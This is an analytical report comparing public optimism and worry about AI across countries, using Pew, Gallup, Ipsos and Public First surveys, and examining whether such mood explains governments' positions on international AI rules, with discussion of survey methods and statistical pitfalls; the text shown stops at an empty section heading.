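# Public optimism about AI across countries and governments' positions on global AI rules

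## What is being compared, and what would count as an explanation?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people associate with the human mind, such as writing, translating, recognising faces or planning a series of steps. Since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in 2022, pollsters have asked adults in dozens of countries how they feel about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data about the field, reports that Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic, while North Americans and Europeans expect less of AI and doubt it more. Over the same years, governments have argued at the United Nations (UN) and elsewhere about whether the world needs common rules for AI and how strict they should be. An obvious guess is that governments ask for limits when their publics are worried about AI and resist them when their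 publics are hopeful.

The United States does not fit the guess. In a June 2026 survey, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, while 9% were more excited than concerned (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Three months later, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). One exception, even a large one, does not refute a tendency that holds across many countries, but anyone who believes in the tendency has to define a worried public and a government's position, and explain how the first could produce the second.

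### Optimism and worry

AI optimism is the share of a country's adults who give a favourable answer about AI in a survey, and AI worry is the share who give an unfavourable one. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing the question asked. In September 2026, Gallup and Pew Research Center published surveys within a week of each other. Each covered 37 countries, but their questions and lists of countries differed. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighs concern. Pew asked people whether they were more concerned or more excited, and Israel was the only country where the mainly excited outnumbered the mainly concerned, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

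A single country can also look worried or optimistic depending on the survey question. About half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in early 2025, which put Brazil among the most worried of the 25 countries in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*. But when the firm Public First asked whether AI would make society better or worse, Brazil had one of the most positive publics, behind Nigeria, Vietnam and India, GZERO Media (2026) reported. Opinion may have changed in the year or so between the polls, but they also measured different things, a feeling about daily life and a forecast for society. The choice of question matters because Brazil's president has called for regulation of AI. Brazil therefore supports the guess that worried publics produce governments that want rules if we use Pew's question, but counts against it if we use Public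 First's.

People can also be optimistic and worried about AI at the same time. When Pew offered a middle answer in 2025, a median of 42% of adults said they were equally concerned and excited, more than the 34% who were mainly concerned or the 16% who were mainly excited. (The median is the middle country's figure when all the countries are ranked.) The polling company Ipsos measures the two feelings separately by asking people whether they agree with a series of statements. In its 2025 survey of 30 countries, which Stanford HAI summarised, 59% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and 52% agreed that such products make them nervous. Those shares add up to 111%, so at least 11% of respondents must have agreed with both statements, and the true overlap is probably much larger. In India, nervousness rose by 14 percentage points in a year and excitement rose by 2.

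A national average hides how opinion is distributed. If an analyst subtracts worry from optimism and gets zero, the country may consist of two hostile camps of equal size, or nearly everyone may feel both optimistic and worried. A government facing two camps has to choose between them, whereas one whose voters mostly have mixed feelings could plausibly subsidise AI and regulate it in the same year without offending many of them.

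### How to read a government's stance

A government's stance is what it does and says about international AI rules. The evidence for it is votes, signatures, official statements and proposals, which do not deserve equal weight.

A treaty, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, creates obligations under international law for the states that ratify it. In this comparison, "binding limits" are such obligations when they restrict how AI is developed or used. A declaration only sets out a shared view, and a state that ignores it faces political consequences at most. "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (the September 2026 call), started by the leaders of Norway and Finland and published on 21 September 2026, also creates no legal obligation for those who sign it. A voluntary pledge is a promise by a state or a company to act in a particular way, again without legal force.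 Because signing a declaration or pledge has so few consequences, it is weak evidence that a government would accept binding limits, though refusing to sign is rather better evidence that it would not.

Most UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. The Assembly can adopt one by consensus, which means that the presiding officer asks for objections and hears none. States don't vote, so one that stays silent may be enthusiastic, indifferent or reluctant. In a recorded vote, the UN publishes each state's choice. The Assembly held a recorded vote in February 2026 to appoint the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which it had created the previous August together with a global dialogue on AI governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The same record gives the result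 as 117 to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

The United States itself requested the recorded vote, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Uruguay's representative regretted the request, speaking for the Group of 77, the bloc in which developing countries negotiate at the UN, often jointly with China. Without the request, there would be no public list of each state's position in this vote. The list is incomplete, since only 121 of the Assembly's 193 members (117 + 2 + 2) recorded a choice. The absence of the other 72 does not show opposition or any other position.

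### Talking, restricting use, restricting development

America's allies, Russia, China and many developing countries all supported the panel in that vote, Newsday reported. The panel was easy to support because it only writes reports and cannot forbid anything. A government's support for a forum or a scientific body is therefore weak evidence that it supports limits on AI.

Limits on use restrict what people may do with an AI system, whoever built it. The best-known proposal concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was referring to these weapons when he told the Assembly in September 2026 that machines must never make life-and-death decisions. Limits on development restrict how capable AI systems may become, how fast, and what testing must come first. These limits mainly affect frontier AI, the most capable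 general-purpose models at a given time, so they first affect the few countries whose companies build those models. Guterres also moved toward such limits by calling for "responsible pacing".

A government can want one of these and refuse another. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France asked for independent audits of AI models and more cooperation on AI in space, defence and cybersecurity. In the same speech, he acknowledged a global race to build frontier models and said that France intended to take part. A table that gave each country one mark for or against "AI regulation" would therefore get France wrong whichever mark it used. The rules also restrict different groups, since a weapons ban affects armies that want the weapon, while a cap on model development affects states that have leading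 AI companies or hope to have them. There is no reason to expect public feeling to weigh equally against both kinds of restriction.

### A chain of four links

Public mood can explain a government's support for global AI rules only if the public is worried about AI, worried people want international limits, the government notices and has reason to respond, and it then acts on that concern abroad. By the same steps, a hopeful public should lead a government to resist such rules, or at least to be indifferent to them.

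**The public is worried.** If this link holds, differently worded surveys should rank countries in roughly the same order. It would fail if the ranking changed with the question, as Brazil's does, or if the differences between countries came from survey methods. Pew interviewed people by phone in Japan and Germany but at home in India and Nigeria, and people may answer a visitor differently. For the United States, the link looks well supported. Roser compiled five differently worded surveys based on random samples, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in each.

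**Worried people want international limits.** If this is right, worried people within any one country should favour such limits more than hopeful people do. If they don't, the explanation fails. Polls on regulation in general cannot settle the question, because a person can want a regulator at home and have no interest in a treaty. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports majorities in all 11 countries of a spring 2024 survey for an independent authority to oversee generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like). Support was strongest in the United Kingdom, at over 80%, and weakest in Italy and South Korea, at about 60%. It also reports that demand for strict rules on workplace AI fell sharply when the scenario put to respondents included new jobs as well as lost ones. Someone whose worry is about employment may see little use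 in an international cap on frontier models.

Pew found that people who are enthusiastic about AI tend to trust their own country more to regulate it. Worried people trust their country less, which might lead them to favor an international body, or they might distrust every authority. The most direct test is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. If including an international treaty raises support for a proposal, and raises it more among worried people, then worry is linked to support for international rules.

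**The government notices and has reason to respond.** If so, governments should follow opinion most closely when they face competitive elections and the issue affects how people vote. They would lack this reason to respond if voters held strong views on AI but voted on other grounds. There are signs of this in the United States. In the Pew figures that Roser cites, concern about AI outweighs excitement for 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans, and Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that neither party has a significant advantage on the issue. A worried voter who finds both parties equally unsatisfactory on AI has no reason to switch parties over it.

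Government policy may also shape public opinion. If a government promotes AI for years and its public becomes more hopeful as a result, a later survey would show opinion and policy in agreement even though opinion had not influenced policy. Stanford HAI notes that Southeast Asians are both the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. We would expect this pattern if governments led opinion, but equally if satisfied citizens were hopeful about most things. Only the order of events can distinguish these explanations.

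If public mood explains a government's position on global AI rules, the position should change after the mood does, and in the same direction. A government that reversed its position on taking office, while public opinion stayed the same, would count against this explanation. So would a government that responded to public worry only with domestic measures. Trump's speech contained a hint of the second case. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice but refused to "stifle growth" for the sake of international control. His stated reason was the economy, not how Americans feel about AI, though stated reasons are not always the real ones.

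Public mood can explain a government's position through this chain only if all four links hold in that country. If, for illustration, each link held independently in seven countries out of ten, all four would hold in about one country in four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Each link could therefore hold in most countries while public mood still explained only a minority of governments' positions.

### Why country averages can mislead

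Plotting worry against support for limits, country by country, skips the middle links and risks the ecological fallacy, the error of inferring how individuals think from a correlation between country averages. Three invented countries with 100 adults each show how badly the inference can fail.

| Invented country | Worried adults | Support for a treaty among the worried | Support among everyone else | Support in the whole country |
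|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50% | 70% | 58% |
| B | 40 | 30% | 50% | 42% |
| C | 20 | 10% | 30% | 26% |

In country A, half of the 60 worried adults support the treaty (30 people), as do 70% of the other 40 (28 people), for a total of 58. The last column shows that support is higher in more worried countries. Yet within each of the three countries, worried people are 20 points *less* likely than the others to support the treaty. Something else, perhaps greater confidence in international organisations, raises support among everybody in A, which is also the most worried country.

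Real surveys show a similar reversal. Between countries, wealth, awareness and worry go together. People in richer countries have heard more about AI, and Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, found concern especially widespread in high-income countries. (Pew uses the World Bank's "high-income" and "middle-income" labels, which are based on national income per person.) Within countries, Pew's 2025 data show the opposite pattern, with less-educated people generally having heard less about AI and leaning towards concern. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the country pattern that worried individuals tend to be better educated. The reversal does not extend to every question. According to TechSpot, better-educated people in many middle-income countries are more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

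Another error is to assume that one thing causes another when a third drives both, which statisticians call confounding. Income is the obvious candidate here. In The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), the Pew researcher Moira Fagan links the greater fear of job losses in richer countries to people there having heard more about AI, since those who have heard more expect more losses. Income could separately affect a government's position through the industries it has to protect or the number of diplomats it can afford to send to negotiations.

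In a hypothetical set of 40 countries, half are high-income and half are middle-income. Of the 20 high-income countries, 15 have worried publics and 5 have hopeful ones, and 80% of governments in each group support a treaty (12 and 4). Of the 20 middle-income countries, 5 have worried publics and 15 have hopeful ones, and 20% of governments in each group support it (1 and 3). Overall, 13 of the 20 governments with worried publics support the treaty (65%), compared with 7 of the 20 with hopeful publics (35%). Public mood produces none of this 30-point gap, because among countries of similar income, governments with worried publics and those with hopeful publics support the treaty at the same rate.

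The remedy is to compare rich countries with each other and middle-income countries with each other, but this works only if each group includes both optimistic and worried publics. Singapore is more useful here than another worried country in western Europe, because it is rich and its public is more excited than nervous on Ipsos's questions. Brazil is similarly useful as a middle-income country with a worried public, if we accept Pew's question as the measure of worry.

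## Which publics are hopeful about AI, and which are worried?

In the surveys of 2025 and 2026, people in the United States, Canada and Australia are among the most worried about AI, and Brazilians are just as worried on Pew's question. The most hopeful publics are harder to name because few countries look hopeful on every question, though Nigeria comes closest. In much of continental Europe, large shares of people are both hopeful and worried about AI, or are undecided.

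### What the pollsters asked and found

Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026, The News International reported. It asked whether people felt more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", as Pew Research Center (2026) worded the question in the United States. In the median country, 37% were mainly concerned and 41% felt both equally. Worry was highest in Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (52% each) and Canada (50%), according to АПН's Russian summary of the results, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026).

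Accounts of the same survey disagree about where more people are mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned. TechSpot counted only Israel, whereas АПН lists Israel (where 29% were mainly excited), Ghana (27%), Nigeria (25%), South Korea (21%) and Bangladesh (10%). Both could be right if the excited lead by only a point or two outside Israel, since a gap that small may be sampling error. Israel is therefore the safest example. Bangladesh hardly counts as hopeful, because if 10% of its people are mainly excited and even fewer are mainly concerned, at least 80% chose the middle answer or gave none.

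Answers to Pew's questions about the economy were gloomier. In almost every country, people were more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years than to increase it. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that this view is more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones. According to АПН, 76% expected fewer jobs in both Australia and South Korea, 71% in the United States and 68% in Greece. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected a gain than a loss, by 27% to 26%, effectively a tie. In every country, more people thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than thought it would narrow it. Pakistan had the largest share expecting a narrower gap, at just 24%.

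Gallup's results look much more positive. Gallup added questions about AI to its 2026 World Poll, a regular survey of adults around the world, in partnership with Microsoft, which sells AI products. The poll will eventually cover more than 140 countries (Lau and Nugroho, *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*), but the first results cover only 37. In 34 of those 37, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

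A country can lean positive overall and still have an unusually worried public. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all rank near the top for worry. None of them is among the three countries where negative feelings prevail. Diego-Rosell called worry about AI "a uniquely Western phenomenon", but noted that results for Germany and France were still missing. The claim is premature without two of the largest Western countries, and Egypt and Palestine also fit it badly. Diego-Rosell suggested that people under a lot of stress may carry some of it into their answers about AI, but said the data cannot separate the two.

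Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about AI's effect on society, and GZERO Media published the results in June 2026. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by the widest margin in the United States and Canada, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria had the most positive balance of answers. Respondents' most common fears were losing jobs, losing control of advanced AI systems, and misuse by people with bad intentions.

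Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 59% of respondents in Ipsos's 2025 survey saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, up from 55% a year earlier. But in the Ipsos AI Monitor 2026, which covered 32 countries, that share fell in 17 of the 28 countries where Ipsos could make a comparison.

### Fifteen countries compared

The table lists nine high-income countries, then six middle-income ones. The second column draws on Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*, which reports that concern outweighed excitement in every country in Pew's 2025 survey except Israel and South Korea. The other Pew columns give percentages of adults, and the last column shows the direction of opinion in Public First's poll. A dash marks missing data.

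| Country | Larger group, Pew 2025 | Mainly concerned, Pew 2025 | Mainly concerned, Pew 2026 | Mainly excited, Pew 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, Pew 2026 | AI's effect on society, Public First 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Concerned | 50 | 52 | 9 | 71 | Most negative |
| Canada | Concerned | 45 | 50 | – | 61 | Most negative |
| Australia | Concerned | 49 | 53 | – | 76 | – |
| United Kingdom | Concerned | – | – | – | 61 | Negative |
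| Germany | Concerned | 29 | – | – | – | Negative |
| France | Concerned | 35 | – | – | 60 | Negative |
| Japan | Concerned | – | – | – | – | – |
| South Korea | Excited | 16 | – | 21 | 76 | – |
| Israel | Excited | 21 | – | 29 | – | – |
| China | Not surveyed | – | – | – | – | – |
| India | Concerned | 19 | – | – | – | Positive |
| Indonesia | Concerned | – | – | – | – | – |
| Brazil | Concerned | 48 | 52 | – | – | Positive |
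| Nigeria | Concerned | – | – | 25 | 26 | Most positive |
| Kenya | Concerned | – | – | – | – | – |

The second column can mislead if read alone, because it lists both India and the United States as "concerned" although only 19% of Indians were mainly concerned in 2025, compared with 50% of Americans. In India, few people were either mainly concerned or mainly excited, and the concerned group was slightly larger than the excited group, or at least not clearly smaller. Pew's 2025 comparison has no data on public opinion in China, which is the most important gap because China has the largest AI industry outside the United States.

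### Where "worried West, hopeful East and South" holds

The United States and Canada are near the top for worry about AI in Pew's data and are the two most negative countries in Public First's. The United States is also one of only three countries where Gallup found more negative feelings than positive. These surveys differ in wording and in how they reached people, so their agreement is good evidence that the worry is real.

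Australia belongs with them despite being in the Asia-Pacific, and on some measures the United Kingdom does too. Dessewffy (2026) reported in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons in a nine-country survey by Mandate said that AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Dessewffy also found that hostility to AI on the political left is more common in Britain and the United States than in continental Europe.

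Concern about AI varies widely across continental Europe. In Pew's 2025 survey, 29% of Germans and 33% of Hungarians were mainly concerned, both below the 25-country median of 34%. France was just above it, at 35%. Concern was much higher in Greece, at 47%, and Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reported that Italy matched the American figure of 50%.

Many continental Europeans have mixed feelings about AI. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 53% of Germans and 49% of French people were equally concerned and excited. In Mandate's survey, between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or said they did not know, according to Dessewffy. The two surveys measured different things, since having mixed feelings is not the same as having no opinion, but both suggest that the German and French governments face a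 less settled public than the US government does.

Southeast Asia appears to be the most hopeful region, but the evidence for this comes from Ipsos's questions about AI products. When Pew asked about AI in daily life in 2025, concern outweighed excitement in Indonesia, as it did nearly everywhere else it surveyed.

Whether South Korea counts as optimistic about AI depends on whether the question is about daily life or the economy. It is a rich country, and in 2025 only 16% of its people were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, the lowest share in Pew's survey. Yet in 2026 South Koreans tied with Australians as the people most likely to expect job losses, and they were the most likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor (54%, against 46% in the United States). They may think that AI will be bad for many workers but good for them personally, or that a country dependent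 on technology exports has no choice but to accept it.

Israel, which is rich and often grouped with the West, is a simpler exception. Its public leaned towards excitement in both of Pew's surveys, though only 29% were mainly excited in 2026.

In Japan, a rich Asian country, concern about AI outweighed excitement in 2025, though Japan was not among the most worried countries. Worry has since grown noticeably among young people there.

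Brazil is the clearest exception to the pattern of a hopeful global South. Pew found that 52% of Brazilians were mainly concerned about AI in 2026, the same share as in the United States. The two countries were also close in 2025, at 48% in Brazil and 50% in the United States, so an odd sample in one year is unlikely to explain the result. Unlike Americans, however, Brazilians were positive on Public First's question.

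Egypt and Palestine are further exceptions on Gallup's measure of feelings. The evidence for hope is better in sub-Saharan Africa, but it comes mainly from West Africa. Nigeria leaned towards excitement in Pew's 2026 survey, had no majority expecting job losses, and was the most positive country in Public First's poll. Ghana also leaned towards excitement on Pew's question about daily life. In Kenya, concern outweighed excitement in 2025. Kenyan opinion may also be less settled than opinion in richer countries, since New Space Economy reports that only 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI at that time, compared with 47% of Americans.

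### Does income or region describe the pattern better?

People in high-income countries are, on average, more negative about AI. Lippert's finding on this matches Public First's poll, in which the five most negative publics all live in rich countries. But countries with similar incomes still differ widely. In Pew's 2025 survey, the share of adults who were mainly concerned ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy among high-income countries. Among middle-income countries, it was 19% in India and 48% in Brazil.

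In some places, region predicts attitudes to AI better than income does. South Korea and India are far apart in income, yet their shares of mainly concerned adults were only 3 points apart in 2025. Rich Singapore also leans towards excitement on Ipsos's questions, as its Southeast Asian neighbours do. But the share of mainly concerned adults varied by 21 points within Europe, from Germany to Italy, and by 33 points between South Korea and Australia, which are both in the Asia-Pacific.

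Grouping countries by language fits the worried end more closely than either. The United States, Canada and Australia were within 5 points of one another in 2025 and within 3 in 2026. Diego-Rosell named six countries as highly worried in Gallup's data, and English is a main or official language in all of them except the Netherlands. Economics Observatory likewise identifies English-speaking countries as the most sceptical. However, worry is almost as high in Italy, Greece and Brazil, and Nigeria, where English is an official language, has one of the most hopeful publics. The worried countries may have news media, politics or early contact with AI products in common, but the survey results alone do not single out any of these.

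The publics of the United States, Canada and Australia give Pew nearly identical answers about AI. If public mood drives policy, their governments should take similar positions on international rules. Any large difference between those positions would need another explanation.

A country's income is the better guide to its public's forecasts about the economy. South Korea is no longer an exception here. It ranks with Australia and the United States among the countries where people are most likely to expect job losses, while only 26% of Nigerians expect them. A plausible reason is that rich countries have more of the office work that current AI systems can do. People in Seoul and Sydney could feel very differently about AI and still expect it to have the same effect on an accountant's job.

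More contact with AI probably doesn't explain the worry by itself. Within countries, people who know more about AI are often more hopeful. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Gallup similarly found that more frequent users generally felt more positive about AI and trusted its answers more. Yet Gault reported that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Diego-Rosell cautioned that Gallup cannot tell whether using AI makes people comfortable with it or comfortable people choose to use it.

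### Is worry growing?

Pew's evidence points to growing worry in some countries. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of mainly concerned adults rose from 45% to 50% in Canada, from 49% to 53% in Australia, from 48% to 52% in Brazil and from 50% to 52% in the United States. Some of this may be chance. Outside the United States, Pew's 2025 survey reached 28,333 adults in 24 countries, according to Pew Research Center (2025), or about 1,180 per country. The 2026 average was about 1,350. With simple random samples of those sizes, a country's figure could easily move by about 4 points between surveys with no change in opinion:

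1.96 × √(0.25/1,180 + 0.25/1,350) ≈ 0.039

Real surveys usually have somewhat larger errors, because interviewers work in selected districts or reach some groups more easily than others. Canada's 5-point rise is therefore fairly convincing, and the 4-point rises in Australia and Brazil are borderline. The American survey in June 2026 had a larger sample, with 3,488 adults and a margin of error of 1.8 points, but a 2-point rise could still be due to chance.

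Another reason for caution is that these four countries had the highest worry in 2026, and countries picked from the top of a table tend to include some whose samples happened to come out high that year. A fair test would compare every country that took part in both surveys.

The median share of mainly concerned adults also rose, from 34% to 37%, but Pew had added countries in the meantime. At least two of the additions, Ghana and Bangladesh, lean towards excitement and would have pulled the median down. The change of countries is therefore less likely to explain the rise, although the other additions could have had a different effect.

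Ipsos's finding for 2026 is weaker than it may sound. If each of the 28 countries had been equally likely to become more or less positive, 17 or more would still have become less positive about one time in six. The result is more persuasive alongside Pew's, because both pollsters found movement in the same direction with different questions. But optimism on the same Ipsos question had risen the year before, so the 2026 fall does not establish a long decline.

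In most countries, older people are still more likely than young people to be mainly concerned about AI, but the recent growth in worry has come from the young, АПН reports. This growth is most noticeable in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. These countries differ in income, region and language, so the growth is not limited to English-speaking countries.

Young adults in the United States have become more worried about AI than adults overall. The share of adults under 30 who were mainly concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, compared with 52% of all adults in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*. The 24-point rise is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

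Expected job losses are part of the reason people worry about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) compared responses from 2024 and 2026 on whether AI will lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% among people aged 18 to 29. It rose by 8 points among those aged 30 to 49, by 3 points among those aged 50 to 64 and by 5 points among those 65 and older. Young adults were less pessimistic than middle-aged adults in 2024 but about as pessimistic in 2026.

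In other countries too, young adults are more worried than older people about AI's effect on jobs. The News International reported that people aged 18 to 34 are more likely than older people to expect job losses from AI in Canada, France, Singapore and Sweden. The same is true in Indonesia, India and Malaysia, which are usually counted among the Asian countries that are hopeful about AI.

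## What lies behind the gap: real differences or the way surveys are done?

Some of the gap between worried and hopeful publics comes from survey methods. In Pew's 2025 data, the difference in worry between rich and middle-income countries shrinks by more than half if we leave out people who gave no answer. Survey methods are much less likely to explain the larger gap between Australia and South Korea, whose publics make the same forecast about jobs but feel very differently about AI. Income, fear for jobs, awareness of AI and the media each explain attitudes in only some countries. Trust in government fits the pattern somewhat better, though it may be as much a result of optimism as a cause.

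### Why Gallup finds hope where Pew finds concern

Gallup found more positive than negative feeling about AI in 34 of 37 countries, while Pew found hardly any country that leaned towards excitement. Pew asks a single question, and people with mixed feelings can choose the middle answer. Lau and Nugroho report that Gallup tried a similar question in test interviews in late 2025, asking 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom whether AI made them feel more hopeful or more worried. Many would not choose. One Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried", and a British one was worried about other people's jobs but not personally. Gallup therefore dropped the question, and its final questionnaire has separate yes/no questions about feelings such as happy, sad and worried.

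Pew's middle answer cannot by itself reverse a country's result, although it looks like the explanation for the gap. A person with both positive and negative feelings adds one to each total on yes/no questions and nothing to either total on Pew's question, so the difference between the totals stays the same.

A country can lean positive on one survey question and negative on another if people with mixed feelings feel the worry more strongly than the hope. Suppose that of 100 people, 20 have only positive feelings about AI, 15 have only negative ones, 50 have both and 15 have neither. On yes/no questions, 70 report a positive feeling and 65 a negative one, so the country leans positive. Among the 50 with mixed feelings, suppose 15 feel the worry more strongly, 5 feel the hope more strongly and 30 feel them equally. On Pew's question, 30 people are then mainly concerned and 25 mainly excited,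 so the country leans towards concern. Mixed feelings are common enough for this to matter. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness are now nearly equal worldwide and that the same people often feel both.

Pew's wording probably adds to the effect. "Concerned" is a mild word and "excited" a strong one, so a person who finds AI useful but not thrilling has no obvious way to say so. American polls collected by Roser suggest how many such people there may be. Pew found that 52% were mainly concerned and 9% mainly excited, while Quinnipiac University found in March 2026 that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% more good than harm. The negative shares are almost the same, but Quinnipiac's positive share is nearly four times as large. This is not a clean test of wording, because expecting harm differs from being concerned. Still, if people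 in other countries respond similarly, Pew's question understates hope more than it overstates worry.

Respondents may also have different technologies in mind. Gallup's interviewees mostly took AI to mean chatbots, and an abstract definition confused them. Gallup now explains AI with examples such as writing text and making images, and names tools that people in each country are likely to know. According to Roser, Pew gave a short definition in 2021, when it first asked its question in the United States, and has since changed the wording. Defining AI by popular tools could well produce more positive answers than asking about its growing role in daily life.

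### Who takes part

GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* uses an online survey of 31,960 people in 33 markets, and Ipsos also does most of its interviewing online. Online panels in poorer countries contain too many city dwellers and educated people, who tend to be more hopeful about AI. This is less of a problem in rich countries, where nearly everyone could in principle join a panel.

Greece shows how large the effect can be even in a rich country. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, found that 20% of Greeks who are online almost constantly were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52% of those online less often. Since 47% of all Greeks were mainly concerned, the constantly online must be about one adult in six. An online panel in which they made up half the sample would put worry at only 36%:

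0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 52% = 36%

Another weakness of many online panels is that anyone can sign up, including people who click through the questions for a reward. Roser excluded all such polls from the American comparison. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel and found 3%.

Surveys of young people in poorer countries may also over-represent those who are well connected. Stuff reported in 2026 that the charity Restless Development and academics at Makerere and Cambridge universities had surveyed 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten African and South Asian countries and the United Kingdom. Nearly 80% expected AI to improve education, and two-thirds used AI every day. But in early 2025, Pew Research Center found that only 14% of Kenyans, 19% of Indians and 20% of Nigerians aged 18 to 34 had heard a lot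 about AI. Awareness has probably grown since then, but daily users are probably still a well-connected minority in those countries.

Pew's random samples avoid most of these problems, but its interview method varies almost exactly with a country's income. In 2025, Pew telephoned people in 13 countries, all rich, and visited people at home in ten, all middle-income except Israel. People may be more polite about technology to a visitor than they are online. Israel, the one rich country with home visits, had the largest share of excited people (29%), while the United States and Australia, where people answered mainly online, were among the most worried. However, Italians were as worried over the telephone as Americans were online, and 48% of Brazilians interviewed at home said they were mainly concerned. Interview method might explain a few percentage points, but hardly the difference between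 Brazil and India.

### Silence, agreement and fear

In several countries, many people gave Pew no answer. They count in the total but in none of the three groups, so the percentages of worried and excited people are both lower than they would be among only those who answered. The table gives Pew's 2025 results for eight countries, in percentages. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

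| Country | Heard a lot about AI | Mainly concerned | Mainly excited | No answer | Mainly concerned, among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47 | 50 | 10 | 2 | 51 |
| Italy | 45 | 50 | 12 | 1 | 51 |
| Japan | 53 | 28 | 16 | 1 | 28 |
| Germany | 51 | 29 | 17 | 1 | 29 |
| South Korea | 21 | 16 | 22 | 1 | 16 |
| Brazil | 22 | 48 | 10 | 5 | 51 |
| Nigeria | 17 | 24 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
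| India | 14 | 19 | 16 | 26 | 26 |

Leaving out people who gave no answer changes the results little in rich countries but considerably in Nigeria and India. With each country counted equally, an average of 36% of adults were mainly concerned in the 16 high-income countries and 32% in the nine middle-income ones. Among people who answered, the averages were 37% and 35%. Before this correction, the average share who were mainly excited was 16% in both groups. People in high-income countries were therefore only slightly more concerned in this survey. Pew's 2026 survey, which covered more countries, found concern especially widespread in high-income countries, so the difference may have grown since.

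The correction assumes that people who didn't answer would have split the same way as those who did, but many of them may have no opinion. Poushter and colleagues note that in a few countries people who knew less about AI were less likely to respond, and in Pew's survey fewer than half of Indians had heard even a little about it. Gallup deals with this by skipping the attitude questions for people who have never heard of AI. If it then calculates percentages only among the rest, its results for poorer countries represent the better-informed part of the public.

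Countries also differ in how readily people agree with survey statements. Some people say yes to most statements, out of politeness or to finish sooner, and this raises both reported optimism and reported worry on agree/disagree items like those Ipsos uses. Stanford HAI describes agreement with eight statements about AI as very high in Indonesia and China, and as consistently among the lowest in Japan. In Pew's forced-choice question, which doesn't ask people to agree with a statement, Japan was less worried than the median country, so its low agreement may not mean that the Japanese dislike AI.

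Some people tend to agree with survey statements in general. Subtracting the share who agree that AI is worrying from the share who agree that it is exciting removes much of this tendency's effect, provided that it affects both answers equally. In India, nervousness rose 14 points and excitement rose 2, so the balance moved 12 points towards worry, regardless of how readily Indians agree with statements in general.

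Respondents in authoritarian countries may also hide their opinions, especially about a technology that the government promotes. But a low level of stated concern does not by itself show that people are afraid to criticise AI. In GlobeScan's survey, 13% of young Chinese called the dangers of AI "very serious", about the same share as among young Italians (13%) and young Japanese (12%), who can criticise AI without risk.

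Researchers can look for hidden opinions with a list experiment. They give half the respondents four statements, and the other half the same four plus "I am worried about AI". Respondents say how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of the second group must be worried. If only 20% said so when asked directly, that would suggest people were holding back. Without such a test, Chinese optimism in online polls deserves less confidence than similar results from South Korea or Israel.

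### India and Italy change places

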